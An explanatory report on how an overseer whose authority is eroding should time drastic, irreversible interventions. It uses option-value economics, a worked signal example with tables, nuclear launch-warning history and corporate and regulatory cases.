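# When to Act While Authority Is Slipping: Timing Drastic Interventions by a Weakening Overseer

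## What is the use-it-or-lose-it problem, and what is waiting worth?

The use-it-or-lose-it problem is deciding when to act against a possible danger while the power to stop it is shrinking and the evidence that would justify using that power has not yet come in. Acting at once may do serious and permanent damage over a danger that was never real, but waiting may mean learning the truth too late for anyone to do anything about it. A board can face this problem with a chief executive, and a state with a rival that is arming.

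The name comes from nuclear strategy. A missile in a silo is a fixed target, so a government that detects an incoming attack has minutes to launch the missile or lose it. In declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019), Jerome Wiesner, a White House science adviser, looked forward to sensors that would detect a Soviet launch early enough for American missiles to be "fired before they are destroyed". The first warning radars were expected to give about fifteen minutes' notice. But a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot turn back. In October 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, advised dropping the option of launching under attack because the warning systems were "just not good enough" to confirm an attack. On 9 November the American air defence command received a false warning of an attack. *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability'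 Still Lingers* (Von Hippel, 2024) quotes the former launch officer Bruce Blair as saying that the crews handling the two most frightening false alarms took eight minutes to cancel them, when the protocol allowed three, and lost their jobs as a result.

A launch decision has to be made in minutes, while this kind of choice usually takes months or years. It is also close to what strategists call pre-emptive action, or action against an attack that looks imminent. Most of the hard cases are preventive. The danger is further off, the evidence for it is weaker, and people feel pressure to act because they expect it to be harder to stop later.

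### Authority on paper and authority in fact

In this report, the overseer is the actor entitled to intervene, and the overseen party is the person, firm, state or system it may intervene against. An overseer often keeps its right to intervene while losing control. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its example, a company's shareholders have limited control over the board, the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

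In Aghion and Tirole's model, the gap between formal and real authority comes from information. The boss can always overrule the subordinate, but she learns what the subordinate's projects are worth only with some probability, which rises with her effort. If she learns their worth, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she approves the subordinate's proposal, because picking blindly would be worse. Her real authority is therefore only as large as her chance of being informed, which overload and urgency both reduce. Getting involved late reduces it too. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it.

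Overseers can lose control for reasons other than ignorance, so questions of timing need a slightly wider definition of real authority. Here it means the ability to make a decision hold against people who may refuse to comply, go to court, or leave and take everything of value with them. OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss the company's chief executive in November 2023, but it took him back within days.

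A drastic intervention is a step that is costly and hard or impossible to undo, such as a dismissal, a seizure, a strike or a shutdown. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs one way. A more usable test, from the blogger MichaelA's (2023) *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, is how much of the effect remains if the actor later regrets the step and changes course. By that test, irreversibility is a matter of degree. A company can rehire an executive, though perhaps not on the old terms, and a state can rebuild a bombed reactor given enough years.

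Erosion is the decline of real authority over time, and it takes three forms. First, authority may run out on a known date, as when a mandate expires. Second, it may be lost suddenly at an unpredictable time, for example through a court ruling or an election. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time of losing authority, given that it has lasted so far. At a constant hazard of 10% a month, an overseer has a 53% chance of still being in control after six months. Third, the overseer may keep its formal authority while intervention achieves less and less, because the overseen party has grown, dispersed its assets or made itself indispensable. Real cases tend to mix these forms.

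In principle, the two sides could agree that the overseen party won't exploit its later strength and the overseer will hold back from drastic action. But a party that is growing stronger often has no way to bind itself to such a promise, which political scientists call the commitment problem. This is one reason an overseer whose lead is shrinking may take a drastic step that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

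### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a similar problem, which writers on technology policy call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow", a passage from his book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

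*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the early ignorance about a technology's effects to the fact that young technologies are still changing. Their effects show only once firms have built them into products, sold them at scale and worked them into economic life, and those same steps make them hard to remove. In Collingridge's setting, then, an overseer can hardly gain knowledge without losing control, because both have the same cause.

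The use-it-or-lose-it problem is broader than Collingridge's dilemma. A regulator whose statute lapses next year loses authority on that date, whether it has learned a great deal by then or nothing at all. Collingridge's formula also describes the two ends of a process, full control with no knowledge and full knowledge with little control, whereas an actual overseer usually has some evidence and some power. Collingridge proposed remedies, including keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that stay controllable, but Genus and Stirling complain that the literature constantly cites the dilemma and neglects the remedies. An overseer that is already losing authority needs to estimate the value of further evidence.

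### Why an irreversible step has to clear a higher hurdle

The basic answer comes from two economics papers on the development of natural areas, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). A government deciding whether to clear a forest for farming can keep it now and still clear it later, but once it clears the forest, it cannot get it back.

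The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives numbers for such a case. Suppose the government waits one period and learns what the forest is worth. If the forest proves valuable, keeping it yields 320 in total and clearing it yields 140. If it proves ordinary, keeping it yields only 60 and clearing it still yields 140. A government that waits can therefore collect 320 in the good case and 140 in the bad one. Committing today to keep the forest for ever means accepting 60 in the bad case, and clearing it today gives up any chance of the 320.

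Economists call the gain from keeping an irreversible decision open until more is known its option value, or quasi-option value in the environmental literature. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, derives its size step by step. Clearing brings a known benefit in each of two periods. Keeping the forest brings a known benefit in the first period and, in the second, a benefit that may turn out small or large. Assume that clearing is the better use of the second period on average. A planner who expects to learn nothing should then clear now whenever clearing is better in the first period, by however little. A planner who will learn the forest's value before the second period should clear now only if the first-period gain is larger than

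a × h × (P − D)

where h is the chance that the forest proves valuable, P is its second-period value in that case, D is what clearing would yield in the second period, and a is the discount factor that turns next period's money into today's. The hurdle is the expected loss in just those cases where the planner would take the decision back if that were possible. Cases in which the new evidence would confirm the decision add nothing to it. Henry's name for this markdown on the irreversible choice is the irreversibility effect.

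People have read too much into this result. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to correct a critic who had confused the option value of waiting with its net benefit. The option value is never negative, but the net benefit is negative when the gain from acting now is large enough to outweigh the option value. Arrow and Fisher had already explained in 1974 that irreversibility lowers a project's benefits, and that the planner then weighs the remaining benefits against the costs in the usual way.

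The argument for waiting also depends on evidence arriving whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann point out that sometimes only acting produces the information. An oil company, for example, can learn what lies under the seabed only by drilling. Similarly, seizing a firm's records may be the only way for an overseer to find out what the firm was doing. In such cases the prospect of learning is a reason to take some action now, though perhaps only a little. If no evidence is coming from any source, there is nothing to gain by delay, as the OECD chapter notes.

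### When the harm is permanent too

In the forest example, clearing closes off a choice and keeping the forest does not. For most overseers, both acting and waiting close off choices. In climate policy, for example, money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait until the science improves. But the warming that occurs in the meantime is very hard to reverse, so there is also a reason to act sooner.

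Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, model a planner who must choose when to make a single investment in cutting a pollutant. The planner has a reason to wait, because the investment can't be recovered, and a reason to act early, because the pollutant lingers in the environment. When uncertainty about the pollutant's build-up is small, the model gives no simple rule for choosing between waiting and acting, but once that uncertainty is large enough, the planner should cut emissions at once. Other models give different answers. For example, Saphores and Carr report that the economist Robert Pindyck found that more uncertainty about the cost of the damage was a reason to delay.

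If the harm is also irreversible, the fact that an intervention cannot be undone does little to settle whether to intervene. Waiting is valuable because it gives the overseer a chance to act later on better evidence, but that chance lasts only as long as the overseer's authority. How much the risk of losing authority should change the decision is a separate calculation, which needs a baseline in which authority is secure.

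### A worked example

Suppose that intervening causes a loss of 40, in any units, whether or not the threat is real, and prevents a loss of 100 if the threat is real. Let p be the overseer's estimate of the probability that the threat is real. The loss from acting now is 40, and the average loss from never acting is 100p. The two are equal when 100p = 40, so the break-even belief is 0.40. An overseer that had to make a final choice today should intervene if p is above 0.40 and stand down if it is below.

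Now suppose that a signal, either an alarm or an all-clear, will arrive next period, and that it is right with probability 0.8 whether or not the threat is real. Assume also that the overseer will keep its authority until then, that the loss cannot occur before the signal arrives, and that delay itself has no cost. The overseer can then wait, intervene on an alarm and stand down on an all-clear. The expected cost of this policy has two parts.

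- An alarm comes with probability 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.6p. Each alarm leads to an intervention costing 40, so interventions cost 8 + 24p on average.
- The signal misses a real threat with probability 0.2p, and each miss costs 100. Misses therefore add 20p.

The total expected loss from waiting is 8 + 44p, and the loss from acting now is 40. Acting now is better when 40 is less than 8 + 44p, which means when p is above 32/44, or about 0.73. The prospect of one fairly good piece of evidence has raised this bar for acting from 0.40.

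| Probability that the threat is real | Cost of acting now | Cost of never acting | Cost of waiting and following the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | 10 | 12.4 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 40 | 25.6 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 50 | 30.0 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 60 | 34.4 |
| 0.73 | 40 | 73 | 40.1 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 80 | 43.2 |

At a probability of 0.50, acting now is the better of the two immediate choices, with a loss of 40. Waiting reduces the loss to 30, so its option value is 10, a quarter of the loss from intervening. The option value peaks at 14.4 at the break-even probability of 0.40 and falls to zero at 0.73.

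Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows why the value of waiting vanishes there. An overseer that starts at 0.50 and gets an all-clear should drop to 0.20, well below the break-even point of 0.40, and stand down. The signal was worth waiting for because it changed the decision. An overseer that starts at 0.80 drops only to 0.50 after an all-clear, so it should intervene whatever the signal and gains nothing by waiting. The bar is the starting probability that an all-clear would lower to exactly 0.40. (An overseer above the bar could also wait, ignore the signal and still lose only 40, because delay does no harm in this example. If delay did any harm, acting now would be better.) There is also a floor at about 0.14, below which even an alarm would not raise the probability to 0.40, so the overseer can leave the matter alone.

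The bar is sensitive to the quality of the evidence. It is 0.50 with a signal that is right 60% of the time and 0.93 with one that is right 95% of the time. It is just as sensitive to the size of the loss. If the threat would cost 200 instead of 100, the bar with the original signal falls from 0.73 to 0.50. An overseer that badly misjudges the stakes will therefore set the wrong bar, even if it accounts for option value carefully.

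The value of waiting varies widely across environmental studies too, so it needs to be estimated case by case. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth and to whom. It also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. Their reluctance to commit now, when they could wait a year and learn more, came to over 75% of what they would pay on average.

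### Too early, too late, and unlucky

An overseer acts too early if it intervenes while the probability of a real threat is below the bar, and too late if it lets its chance to intervene pass while the probability is above the bar. The probability should be judged on the evidence available at the time, including evidence the overseer could easily have obtained, since otherwise an overseer could excuse bad timing by not looking. The outcome doesn't determine whether the timing was bad, because a decision can be right given that evidence and still turn out badly.

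Suppose 100 overseers are in the position described in the example. Each faces a separate threat that has a 0.50 probability of being real, and each waits for the signal, as it should. On average, 50 of the threats are real. Of the 100 overseers, 40 get a correct alarm and intervene, 10 get a false alarm and intervene for nothing, 40 get a correct all-clear, and 10 get a false all-clear and suffer the full loss. The 50 interventions and 10 disasters add up to a total loss of 3,000, compared with 4,000 if all the overseers had acted at once. Waiting was the better policy, even though a fifth of the overseers who followed it made a visible mistake.

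All 10 disasters happened to overseers that waited. A historian who started from the disasters would find early warnings and a decision to delay in each case, and could reasonably conclude that delay is foolish. The study would omit the 40 overseers that waited and then rightly did nothing, because they had no disaster.

Historical cases can also make intervention look needless, because a successful intervention removes the evidence that it was needed. The 40 overseers that acted on a correct alarm have no disaster to point to, and from the outside they may look just like the 10 that acted on a false one. There is no reason to expect this to cancel the opposite bias, in which remembered disasters make waiting look foolish. A fair sample would follow every occasion on which an overseer seriously considered acting, including the uneventful ones, but collections of historical cases rarely do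 this.

Even within a single case, knowing the outcome changes how the evidence looks. Warnings that came true stand out more than those that didn't, so the outcome seems to have been foreseeable. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

The 1970s debate over missile silos shows how the two ways of judging can give different answers. American hawks feared a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles would be accurate enough, to within about 1,000 feet, to destroy American missiles in their silos. As von Hippel recounts, the Committee on the Present Danger, which a group of them founded in 1976, did not accept the intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet accuracy and pressed for an outside review. The review leaned towards the worst case, as did later CIA estimates. Papers from a Soviet official's archive later showed that Soviet missiles still lacked the necessary accuracy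 when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

The archive shows that the fear was mistaken, but not that it was unreasonable, since nobody could have read the archive in 1976. The committee should be judged on whether its members had good grounds for setting aside the lower estimate in front of them. There are stronger grounds for criticising the policy of launching under attack, which the Pentagon adopted as an interim measure and has kept ever since. Its supporters reasonably argued that the threat of a prompt launch would deter a Soviet first strike. But Odom had described the weakness of the warning systems in 1979, while the policy was taking shape, so officials could have weighed that objection then. No false alarm has led to a launch since, but officials could not have known that at the time, so it does not count in the policy's favour.

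## How far should erosion lower the bar for acting?

In the worked example, an overseer that can count on keeping its authority should intervene at once only if it puts the probability of a real threat above 0.73. Suppose now that it may lose its authority before the signal arrives, and let s be the probability that its authority survives the wait. If the authority survives, the overseer follows the signal and its average loss is 8 + 44p, as before. If the authority lapses, the overseer can do nothing, whatever the signal turns out to be, and its average loss is 100p. The expected loss from waiting is therefore

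s × (8 + 44p) + (1 − s) × 100p

Acting now still costs 40. The two losses are equal, and the overseer is exactly at its bar, when

p = (40 − 8s) / (100 − 56s)

The table gives the bar for the 80% signal, and for a weaker and a stronger signal by the same method.

| Probability that authority survives the wait | Bar with a 60% signal | Bar with an 80% signal | Bar with a 95% signal |
|---|---|---|---|
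| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the 80% signal, a 10% chance of losing authority lowers the bar for acting only from 0.73 to 0.66. A 50% chance lowers it to 0.50 and removes most of the reason to wait.

Erosion also makes the quality of the evidence matter less. If the overseer has an even chance of losing authority, improving the signal's accuracy from 60% to 95% raises the bar only from 0.43 to 0.55, and a perfect signal would raise it only to 0.57. The promise of an excellent investigation is therefore a weak reason to wait if the overseer may well be powerless by the time the investigators report.

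The bar depends heavily on how long the evidence takes, because the overseer's authority has to survive until it arrives. At a constant hazard of 10% a month, the bar for an 80% signal is 0.66 if the signal is a month away, 0.58 at three months, 0.51 at six months and 0.45 at a year. Getting the same evidence sooner has the same effect on the bar as making the authority more secure.

The higher an overseer's estimate of the threat, the more secure its authority must be for waiting to make sense. At an estimate of 0.45, just above break-even, it should wait if its authority has a 29% chance of surviving. At 0.50 the chance must be better than even, at 0.60 it must be 78%, and at 0.70 it must be 96%.

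### Why the bar stops at break-even

The bar in the table never falls below 0.40, however fast authority erodes. An overseer that waits can still decide never to intervene, so waiting is at least as good as never intervening. Below the break-even belief, never intervening is already better than intervening now, so waiting is better too. This argument doesn't depend on the signal or the speed of erosion.

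An overseer that thinks there is a 0.30 probability of a real threat can wait for the signal at an average loss of 21.2 if its authority is secure. That loss rises to 25.6 if it has an even chance of losing authority, and to 30 if it is certain to lose it. Erosion therefore makes the overseer worse off by as much as 8.8. But intervening today would bring a loss of 40, so the overseer would lose 10 more than by doing nothing, in order to avoid wasting a power that was worth at most 8.8. "Use it or lose it" encourages this mistake by implying that the lapse of a power is a loss in itself.

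Writing the bar in terms of odds shows where the value of waiting goes. If the threat is unreal, an overseer that ends up not intervening saves 40. If the threat is real, not intervening costs a net 60, which is the loss of 100 less the 40 saved. An overseer that waits will intervene against an unreal threat only if its authority survives and the signal is a false alarm, so it fails to intervene with probability 1 − 0.2s. Against a real threat it fails to intervene with probability 1 − 0.8s. The savings and the costs balance when

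p / (1 − p) = (40 / 60) × (1 − 0.2s) / (1 − 0.8s)

The left-hand side is the odds that the threat is real, and 40/60 is the break-even odds. The last fraction measures how well waiting discriminates between unreal threats and real ones. With secure authority it is 4, since the overseer is four times as likely to spare an unreal threat as a real one. If authority has an even chance of surviving, the fraction is 1.5. If authority is certain to lapse, it is 1, because the overseer then spares every threat. Erosion takes away the overseer's ability to treat the two cases differently, and once that ability is gone, the overseer must choose between acting now and never acting.

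### A risk that lasts for years

The example allows only one wait, for one signal, whereas most overseers can put off a decision again and again. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solve the problem for a firm that can pay a fixed cost F at any time, once and irrevocably, for a project with benefits worth V. One of their illustrations is a government that plans to build a canal through the Everglades. They assume that V moves at random, with percentage changes that are independent from one moment to the next (a process called geometric Brownian motion). The firm should act the first time that the ratio of benefit to cost, V/F, reaches

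β / (β − 1)

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( ((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2(r + λ)/σ² )

The notation, apart from λ, follows a survey by Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues (2010), *Strategic investment under uncertainty*. The symbols mean the following.

- r is the yearly discount rate, which turns later gains into today's values.
- δ is the amount by which the expected growth of the benefit falls short of r, so r − δ is the growth rate itself. If r and δ are equal, the benefit should on average stay level.
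- σ is the volatility of the benefit, roughly the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change.
- λ is the hazard rate, here per year.

The number β measures how quickly the prospect of acting later loses value. If the firm will act when V reaches C, a payment of 1 due at that moment is worth (V/C)^β today. For example, if β is 2 and V is half of C, the payment is worth 1/4. A higher β makes a later payment worth less, so the firm has less reason to wait for a high ratio.

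McDonald and Siegel model sudden loss by letting V drop to zero at a random moment, which they show is equivalent to an option that expires on an unknown date. Over t years, the option's chance of surviving is e^(−λt) and the discount factor is e^(−rt). Their product is e^(−(r + λ)t), so the hazard rate λ adds to the discount rate r.

The next table uses a discount rate of 4%, a benefit that stays level on average (δ is also 4%) and a volatility of 20%.

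| Hazard rate λ, per year | Chance of losing authority within a year | Average time until loss | β | Benefit-to-cost ratio at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10 years | 3.19 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 2 years | 5.72 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 63% | 1 year | 7.73 | 1.15 |

With no erosion, the overseer should wait until the benefit of intervening is twice its cost. The later journal version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), gives the same multiple as optimal for reasonable parameter values. A hazard of 0.1 removes more than half of the required margin over cost, a much larger effect than a one-in-ten risk has in the signal example, because here the overseer would otherwise wait longer. At a 4% discount rate, a year's delay loses little value, and much of the value of waiting comes from changes that may take a decade to arrive. By then, an overseer with a hazard of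 0.1 will more likely than not have lost its authority.

Further increases in the hazard have less effect. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1 lowers the ratio only from 1.21 to 1.15. The ratio never reaches 1 at any finite hazard, because a benefit that fluctuates this much can change appreciably in a few months. McDonald and Siegel find that acting at break-even is right only if the benefit has no variance or is falling infinitely fast.

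In the terms of the example, V is 100p and F is 40, so ratios of 2.00, 1.46, 1.21 and 1.15 correspond to beliefs of 0.80, 0.58, 0.48 and 0.46. This translation is loose because V can grow without limit in the model, while a probability can't exceed 1 and moves less and less as it nears certainty. The rule fits better when the overseer's main doubt is how large the harm would be. The general pattern carries over safely: the bar falls towards break-even and stops there. The survey describes the same pattern in a model of a firm that may lose a market to a competitor with unknown costs. The firm's bar lies between break-even and the bar it would set if it ignored the competitor.

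### When the bar keeps falling, and when it stays put

A constant hazard of losing authority lowers the bar for acting, but the bar does not keep falling over time. An overseer that still has its authority after a year has the same prospects as on the first day, so it has no reason to change its standard. In McDonald and Siegel's derivation, the problem does not depend on calendar time.

The signal example works the same way if new signals keep coming. Suppose that an independent 80% signal arrives every month and the overseer has a 10% chance of losing its authority in each month. The bar is then 0.78 in the first month and 0.78 in every later month for as long as the authority lasts. (It is higher than the 0.66 in the table because the overseer can now look forward to more than one signal.)

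A known expiry date has a very different effect. If authority is fully secure until that date and waiting carries no penalty, the bar is the level of belief that would fall to exactly 0.40 if every remaining signal were an all-clear. That level is 0.98 with three signals still to come, 0.91 with two, 0.73 with one and 0.40 with none. McDonald and Siegel's formula does not cover this case, which they call the important omission in their model. They note that it usually has no exact solution and needs numerical methods.

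Some deadlines fall between a constant hazard and a fixed date because their timing is uncertain but they become more likely as time passes. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, studied these to understand how people and animals make quick perceptual decisions. An observer sees a stream of noisy data and must say which of two hypotheses is true before a random deadline. Each step of delay carries a small penalty, and missing the deadline carries a larger one. Frazier and Yu prove that the observer should answer as soon as its belief reaches either of two thresholds, one for each hypothesis. The thresholds move closer together over time and eventually meet, whereas they stay fixed if there is no deadline.

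The proof requires that the longer the observer has gone without reaching the deadline, the less likely it is to get any given amount of extra time. Frazier and Yu also ran simulations in which the data pointed the right way only 55% of the time and the deadline averaged 40 steps. When they made the timing of the deadline more uncertain but kept the average the same, the best policy was to decide earlier and on less evidence, because an early cutoff became more likely. An overseer that expects to lose power "in about a year" should therefore be more willing to act in the early months than one that knows the exact date.

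Frazier and Yu's result rests on the assumption that the penalty for missing the deadline is at least half the penalty for a wrong answer. If it is smaller, an observer in doubt may prefer to let time run out, and can then become less willing to decide as the deadline approaches. Officials may be in this position even when the public is not. A director who dismisses an executive over a false alarm will be blamed, but one whose term ends before the facts emerge may not be, so a director near the end of a term has an incentive to wait.

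The danger of losing authority can also fall over time. In *Under Pressure*, Camboni and Durandard (2024) study a wide class of problems in which the pressure of a random deadline changes. They prove that if the deadline leaves the decision-maker no better off than acting would, rising pressure narrows the range of beliefs at which waiting is right, and falling pressure widens it. The reverse is true if the deadline brings something better than acting, such as a full revelation of the truth. An overseer that expects a decisive disclosure at an unknown date therefore has more reason to wait as the disclosure becomes more likely.

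An election is a simple case of pressure that rises and then falls. Suppose an overseer has an even chance of losing its powers in next month's vote but will be secure if it survives, and the 80% signal will arrive after the vote. Its bar for acting is 0.50 before the vote and 0.73 afterwards. If it puts the probability that the threat is real at 0.60, it should act before the vote. If it doesn't act and survives, it should wait for the signal, even though it has learned nothing new about the threat.

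An overseer that keeps its authority may also learn that it was safer than it thought. Suppose it starts out thinking that its monthly chance of losing authority is equally likely to be 5% or 30%, for an average of 17.5%. If it still has its authority after six months, the lower figure has become about six times as likely as the higher one, and the average drops to about 8.4%. Its bar for acting should rise accordingly. People who have announced several last chances to act, and were still able to act after each one, should make the same correction.

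*Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2026) analyses a problem much closer to the overseer's. A firm is interviewing a candidate who would be either a gain or a loss, depending on their true ability. The interviews give noisy evidence of that ability, and another employer may take the candidate at any moment. If the firm never hires, it gains and loses nothing, just as an overseer that never acts avoids the downsides of intervening. The firm should hire as soon as its belief that the candidate is good reaches a bar that varies over time.

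Under conditions that include a fixed final date, Campbell and colleagues prove that the bar ends at

c₀ / (c₀ + c₁)

Here c₀ is the loss from taking a bad candidate and c₁ the gain from taking a good one, each multiplied by the chance that such a candidate is still available at the end. For the overseer, intervening against an unreal threat loses 40 and intervening against a real one gains a net 60. If the chance of keeping authority is the same whether or not the threat is real, it cancels out, and the bar ends at 40/100, the break-even belief. The proof recasts the hiring decision as a financial option and uses the fact that exercising an option below its strike price is never profitable. So the bar can't fall below break-even before the final date either.

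The bar can take several paths to that end point. If good and bad candidates disappear at the same rate, and that rate never slows, the bar never rises. If good candidates disappear faster, the bar can rise for most of the period and then drop steeply near the end. The end-point result also assumes that the rate of disappearance never slows and that the firm has some chance of still having the candidate on the last day.

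The distinction between steady decay and a hard deadline also appears in statistics. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) examines how aggressively a researcher should bet against a hypothesis when rejecting it late is worth less than rejecting it early. An approximately constant betting rule works when the value decays exponentially, as it does under a constant hazard. With a hard deadline, the bets need to change with the time left and the evidence so far.

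### When authority survives but achieves less

Erosion can also make authority less effective without removing it. Suppose authority is certain to survive the wait, but a late intervention averts only 70 of the 100. An overseer that waits and then acts on a correct alarm loses 40 by intervening and another 30 that the intervention fails to avert. The average loss from waiting and following the signal rises from 8 + 44p to 8 + 68p, and the bar falls from 0.73 to 0.47.

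That is a bigger drop than a 30% chance of losing authority outright would cause, which would put the bar at 0.57. Lost effectiveness reduces the benefit of intervening but not the downside. Acting in time against a real threat gains a net 60. A 30% chance of being unable to act reduces that to 42 on average, whereas a 30% loss of effectiveness reduces it to 30.

McDonald and Siegel's rule shows the same difference. Gradual weakening raises δ because the benefit of acting shrinks each year. If δ rises from 4% to 14%, so that the benefit declines by 10% a year on average, the ratio at which to act falls from 2.00 to 1.19, whereas a 10% hazard of sudden loss lowers it only to 1.46. An overseer watching for a hostile vote or court ruling may therefore be neglecting the more urgent problem if the firm it oversees is moving its assets out of reach. Still, weakening has to be very fast to remove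 the margin over cost. Even when the benefit shrinks by 25% a year, McDonald and Siegel find reasonable cases in which the investor should wait until benefits exceed costs by as much as 20%.

In the one-signal example, waiting loses all its value well before late intervention becomes useless. An alarm would raise the overseer's belief from 0.40 to 0.73. But once acting late would avert only 55 of the 100, the expected benefit of acting after an alarm is just 0.73 × 55, or 40, which is not enough to make it worthwhile. The bar is then back at break-even, even though the overseer has kept all its formal powers.

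Gradual weakening also raises the lower limit, the belief below which even an alarm would not justify action. A chance of sudden loss does not change this limit, because an overseer that keeps its authority can still use it as effectively as before. When late action averts only 70, the range of beliefs at which waiting for the signal is worthwhile narrows from 0.14–0.73 to 0.25–0.47. Weakening is therefore a reason for overseers with beliefs between 0.47 and 0.73 to act sooner, and for those with beliefs between 0.14 and 0.25 to drop the matter.

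### Can a deadline delay action?

A company with an exclusive licence to develop a gas field or use part of the radio spectrum may prefer to leave it unused, so governments sometimes add "use or lose" terms that let regulators revoke an idle licence after a time limit. Dosi and Moretto (2009), in *Licences, "Use or Lose" Provisions and the Time of Investment*, find that the risk of losing the licence generally makes early investment more likely. They also find that if the cost of the equipment is expected to fall, the provision can lengthen the expected time until investment, compared with letting the company choose the date.

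The cost of intervening can also fall with time. A board may need months to line up a successor, and a regulator may need months to prepare a case that will stand up in court. Suppose this preparation would cut the cost of intervening from 40 to 30 by the time the signal arrives. An overseer with secure authority should then wait even if the threat is certainly real, because the harm cannot occur before then and intervening will soon cost less. With an even chance of losing authority, the bar for acting is 0.54, compared with 0.50 when the cost stays the same.

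This small example does not reproduce Dosi and Moretto's reversal, because falling costs favour delay but erosion still favours action. Their finding concerns the average date at which licence-holders invest under a particular kind of provision, and overseers may not behave the same way. It is still a reason to doubt that a deadline will always speed up a decision. A legislature that gives a regulator a sunset date, hoping to force it to use its powers, should check whether the cost of using them is falling.

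### What the break-even belief has to include

The break-even floor is only as reliable as the figures for losses and harms behind it. The 40 and the 100 cover a single threat, but an intervention may also affect the overseer's ability to deal with the next one. If acting now would preserve authority worth 10 for later use, the net loss from acting falls from 40 to 30 and the break-even belief is 0.30. If acting would use up goodwill or legal standing worth 10, the break-even belief is 0.50. An overseer with a belief of 0.35 could therefore be right to act, but it would have to show that intervening protects its authority. Showing that its authority is slipping is not enough, because it may be slipping just as much after the intervention.

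A real threat may also cause harm before the signal arrives. If the chance of this is 20%, the bar falls from 0.73 to 0.60 when authority is otherwise secure. The floor stays at 0.40, because the harm from never acting already includes any harm that comes early.

All these calculations assume that the overseer cares only about average losses and that the other party does not change its behaviour in response. They also mostly assume that authority is equally likely to lapse whether or not the threat is real. Uncertainty about s is less of a problem for a single wait. The expected loss from waiting is linear in s, so an overseer that thinks its chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 can use the average, 0.5.

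Misjudging s in either direction can increase an overseer's average loss. Suppose the overseer believes 0.60. If its authority has a 0.9 chance of surviving but it thinks the chance is 0.5, it will act at once and lose 40, when waiting would have lost 37 on average. If the true chance is 0.5 but it thinks the chance is 0.9, it will wait and lose 47 on average, when acting would have lost 40. Overestimating s is therefore the worse error at this belief, since it adds 7 to the loss rather than 3. At a belief of 0.52, underestimating s is worse, adding about 7 to the loss, while overestimating it adds between 1 and 2.

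People who favour intervention have a motive to say that time is running out, and those who oppose it have a motive to say that there is plenty. With the 80% signal, persuading the overseer that its authority is about to vanish can lower the bar from 0.73 to 0.40 without any new evidence about the threat. Persuading it to act at a belief below 0.40 takes an argument about the threat itself or about the harm intervening would do.

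## Does waiting still bring better evidence?

The calculations so far assume that the evidence stays equally good however much authority the overseer has lost. But overseers often depend for evidence on the party they oversee. A chief executive's staff write the papers that the board reads, and manufacturers run many of the safety tests that regulators rely on. As the overseen party grows stronger, it may gain more control over what the overseer sees. (When OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive in 2023, the reason they gave was a lack of candour with the board.)

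In the worked example, if the overseer has a 90% chance of keeping its authority, a drop in the signal's accuracy from 80% to 60% lowers the bar from 0.66 to 0.48. If accuracy stayed at 80%, the chance of keeping authority would have to fall to 43% to lower the bar as much. An overseer can therefore lose most of its reason to wait while keeping almost all of its power to intervene.

An overseer that doesn't notice the signal has become less accurate may wait when acting at once would be better. With a belief of 0.60, an overseer that still thinks the signal is 80% accurate will wait, expecting to lose 37 on average. If the signal is really only 60% accurate, waiting and following it loses 46, compared with 40 for acting at once.

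An overseen party with something to hide will suppress alarms rather than add errors evenly. Suppose it suppresses half of them, true and false alike, so that an alarm comes with probability 0.4 if the threat is real and 0.1 if it is not. An alarm that gets through still raises a belief from 0.50 to 0.80. But an all-clear now lowers that belief only to 0.40, instead of 0.20, because the party may have suppressed an alarm. If authority is secure, this lowers the bar for acting from 0.73 to 0.50. The overseer should therefore take alarms as seriously as before but trust all-clears much less.

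Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured this kind of distortion in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. An independent agency took its own readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Judged against those readings, 29% of audits falsely reported emissions within the legal limit, and many of the false readings sat just below it. The market price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

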